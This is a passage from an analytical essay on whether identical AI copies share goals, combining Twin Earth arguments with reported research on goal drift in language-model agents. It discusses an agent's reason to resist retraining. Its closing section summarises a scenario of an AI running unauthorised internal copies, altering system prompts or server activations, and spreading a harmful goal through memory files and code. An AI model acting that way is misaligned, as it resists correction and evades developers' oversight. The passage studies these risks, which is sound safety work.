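The sender doesn't need to know which theory of content is right, because it wants copper in the bins and a copy that delivers copper serves it equally well, whatever the copy's goal is about. But if the sender's goal is indexical, so that it wants only its own bin full, a copy may be a competitor. An agent with a final goal about its own goals, which Bostrom lists as a special case, would need to know more.

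The theories differ over whether an agent should accept a move. If present surroundings determine goals, an agent that wants copper has the same reason to resist a move to Plant B as to resist retraining, because it would eventually be content with the alloy. If training history determines them, the move doesn't threaten the agent's goal, and the agent only has reason to ask for a better test.

Keeping a goal may even require a change inside the agent. *The Superintelligent Will* says in a note that an agent whose picture of the world changes may rewrite its goal in the new terms to preserve it. Suppose an agent has a single category for metals that give the same readings as copper, and then learns that there are two such metals. It might have to alter its internal goal state to go on wanting copper. If it did this by altering its weights, the checksum would change even though the goal had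 stayed the same.

### When the copies meet

Suppose the copies at the two plants can exchange messages, and both examine an image and a conductivity reading of the same fitting from Plant B. Because they are identical, both classify it as "copper". If their training on copper determines what they mean by "copper", they agree and are both wrong. If their present surroundings determine it, they only seem to agree, because the copy at Plant A means copper and is wrong, while the copy at Plant B means the alloy and is right.

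The two copies can seem to disagree only if they have different information. If the copy at Plant A also receives a laboratory report, it may say, "That isn't copper," while the copy at Plant B says it is. On the training view, they really disagree, and the copy at Plant B is wrong. On the present-surroundings view, they are talking about different things, and both are right. For an internalist, they may be like two people on the telephone, one saying "It's raining here" and the other "It isn't raining here".

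The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons have used a similar case since 1991 to argue against externalism about moral words. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (Hambly 2024) sets out their reasoning. They target Richard Boyd's theory that a word refers to whatever property tends, over time, to make people's beliefs involving the word more accurate about that property. Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth where people use "right" much as we do, to guide action and to praise. But a property from a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results, regulates our use of the word, while a property from a theory based on duties regulates theirs. Boyd's theory then implies that we aren't contradicting each other when we call an act right and they deny it, but Horgan and Timmons think we obviously are.

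Several philosophers have tried to explain the conflict without giving up Boyd's theory. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli suggests that the conflict may be about what to do. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that the two sides disagree about which concepts to use. Janice Dowell doubts that ordinary speakers can judge whether they disagree with speakers of an imaginary language.

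Hambly avoids these replies by using a single thinker, Switched Simon, who has moved from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". Simon reasons that James did what he ought to do on the new planet and John did what he ought to do on Earth, so both have done what they ought at least once. If the causal theory is right, "ought" may change its meaning between Simon's premises, which would make the inference invalid. Hambly finds it highly plausible that the meaning stays the same. This is less clear for "water", because what "water" refers to plausibly depends on the liquid people were in contact with when they introduced the word. If "ought" worked that way, our ancestors could not at first have been wrong about what they ought to do.

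A defender of the causal theory can reply that some properties are more natural than others and that words tend to refer to the more natural ones, so both planets' words refer to the same property. Hambly doubts this because, on David Lewis's account, a property's naturalness depends on the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics, and that length seems irrelevant to what anyone ought to do.

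Copies that pool their records face a version of Simon's problem. If each reports 500 copper fittings, a shared log will show 1,000. On the present-surroundings view, that total combines two meanings of "copper", and on the training view, one of the two reports is false. Either view is tolerable for a metal. But if the copies' goal is to share out deliveries fairly, the staff at one plant may call equal shares fair while the staff at the other favour whoever ordered first. Even if each copy follows local usage, the copies seem to disagree about what is fair, so it is harder to accept that they only mean different things by the word. A theory that works for goals about copper may therefore fail for goals about fairness, and developers often want agents to have both kinds of goal.

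*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu, 2018) describes a way to tell the two kinds of concept apart. After a crash, an astronaut judges that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five people. An alien nurse then says that aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts on the astronaut's home planet, and that the crash has scrambled the astronaut's moral judgement. Sinhababu thinks this doesn't settle whether pushing the man is right. But if the astronaut learned that XYZ had regulated the word "water" at home, that would settle what water is.

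Similar questions apply to an LLM agent. If it learned that everything people called "copper" in its training data was really an alloy, it might conclude that copper is that alloy. But if it learned that prejudice had shaped how people used "fair" in that data, it might refuse to conclude that prejudice is fair, as developers would presumably hope.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Everyone agrees about which metal the agent was trained on, which metal is in the bin and how the arm moves. Someone at Plant B may therefore object that the disagreement is perhaps only about how to use the word "goal".

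In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers discusses an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. They agree about where both were at every moment, so the argument ends once they distinguish two senses of "go round". Chalmers calls a dispute broadly verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. To test for this, he suggests barring the expression and seeing whether they still disagree.

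Much of the dispute about strict duplicates disappears without the word "goal". We can still say that copper shaped the agent's state, that the alloy now causes that state, and that the same state would arise at either plant. Our predictions are the same whichever of these facts we call the goal.

Chalmers also points out that verbal questions can have serious consequences, as in laws and contracts. Suppose a regulation requires plants to report changes in an agent's goal separately from its errors. If the agent puts 500 alloy fittings in the bin during a shift, the training view implies 500 errors and no change of goal, while the present-surroundings view may imply a change of goal and no errors. A regulator who noticed this ambiguity could avoid it by requiring plants to report any fitting that isn't copper.

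The right correction depends on which goal the copy has. If it has the right goal and a false belief about the metal, engineers should correct the belief. Retraining could make things worse, because an agent penalised for picking up fittings with copper's readings would learn to refuse copper too. If the copy's goal is to get those readings, better information won't help, and engineers have to change the goal or the equipment.

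Until the copy learns of the difference, its behaviour fits every description of its goal equally well. After that, an agent that wants copper will tend to stop, while one that wants the readings will tend to carry on. The copy's response is therefore evidence about which repair it needs.

Strict duplicates would respond to the news in the same way, however, so their responses can't show whether training or present surroundings determine what their shared state is about. For an engineer choosing a repair, that part of the dispute is little more than a disagreement about words, though it remains a substantive question for philosophers of language, who study what determines meaning.

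### How copies come to differ in use

Copies with the same weights can come to pursue different things for more ordinary reasons. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximising profit, and news stories and emails then favoured a competing one, such as cutting emissions, without telling the agent to switch. If an agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal when there was no such pressure, and 60% when there was, its drift score would be 0.2. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt that told the agent to ignore emissions reduced drift significantly.

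Newer models resist this kind of pressure better but can pick up drift from another agent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from a similar handover.

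In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, in line with the record of their earlier trades. A copy given the new prompt and an empty context would have had no record of earlier trades to follow.

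Some of this drift may not be a change of goal. In some runs, models named the right goal and put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. For some models, drift fell when the prompt stated that existing holdings counted as part of the budget, so these models may have misunderstood what the goal required.

The values a model learned in training also affect which way it drifts. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow. One rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code favoured security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run. It rarely drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Checking only the first task would have missed most of this drift.

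The format of a question can be enough to change whether a model's answer is misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on insecure code that the training data presented as educational. The GPT-4.1 version gave more misaligned answers to a question about gender roles when the question came in a template resembling some training examples. The GPT-4o version showed no substantial increase.

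None of these results requires externalism, because the copies received different text. But they show that matching checksums are weak evidence of a shared goal, even if internal state alone determines goals.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how such differences could become dangerous. An AI with largely benign motives might adopt a harmful goal in a rare situation that pre-release testing didn't cover, and pass it to other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet. As a partial precedent, the post cites a period when xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. A more capable AI might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company and use them to alter system prompts or the servers that run the model. For instance, it could make the servers add a fixed pattern to the model's activations, which would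 change its behaviour without changing the weights file.

In the post, Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers. At the time, it still thought the danger quite unlikely for current models, because they were poor at long, stealthy plans, but it expected that to change soon. Of the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread. It recommends auditing models throughout deployment rather than assuming that their motives will stay as they were at the start.

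The post's main reason for concern, which resembles goal-content integrity, is that an AI with an ambitious long-term goal has an incentive to give other copies the same goal, so that more of them work towards it. But if the AI acquired the goal from its context, its weights don't contain the goal, so copying them wouldn't pass it on. The AI would have to pass on the text or activations that produced the goal. For the same reason, developers who restart the AI from its original weights will remove the goal only if they also clean up the notes, code and prompts that could bring it back.
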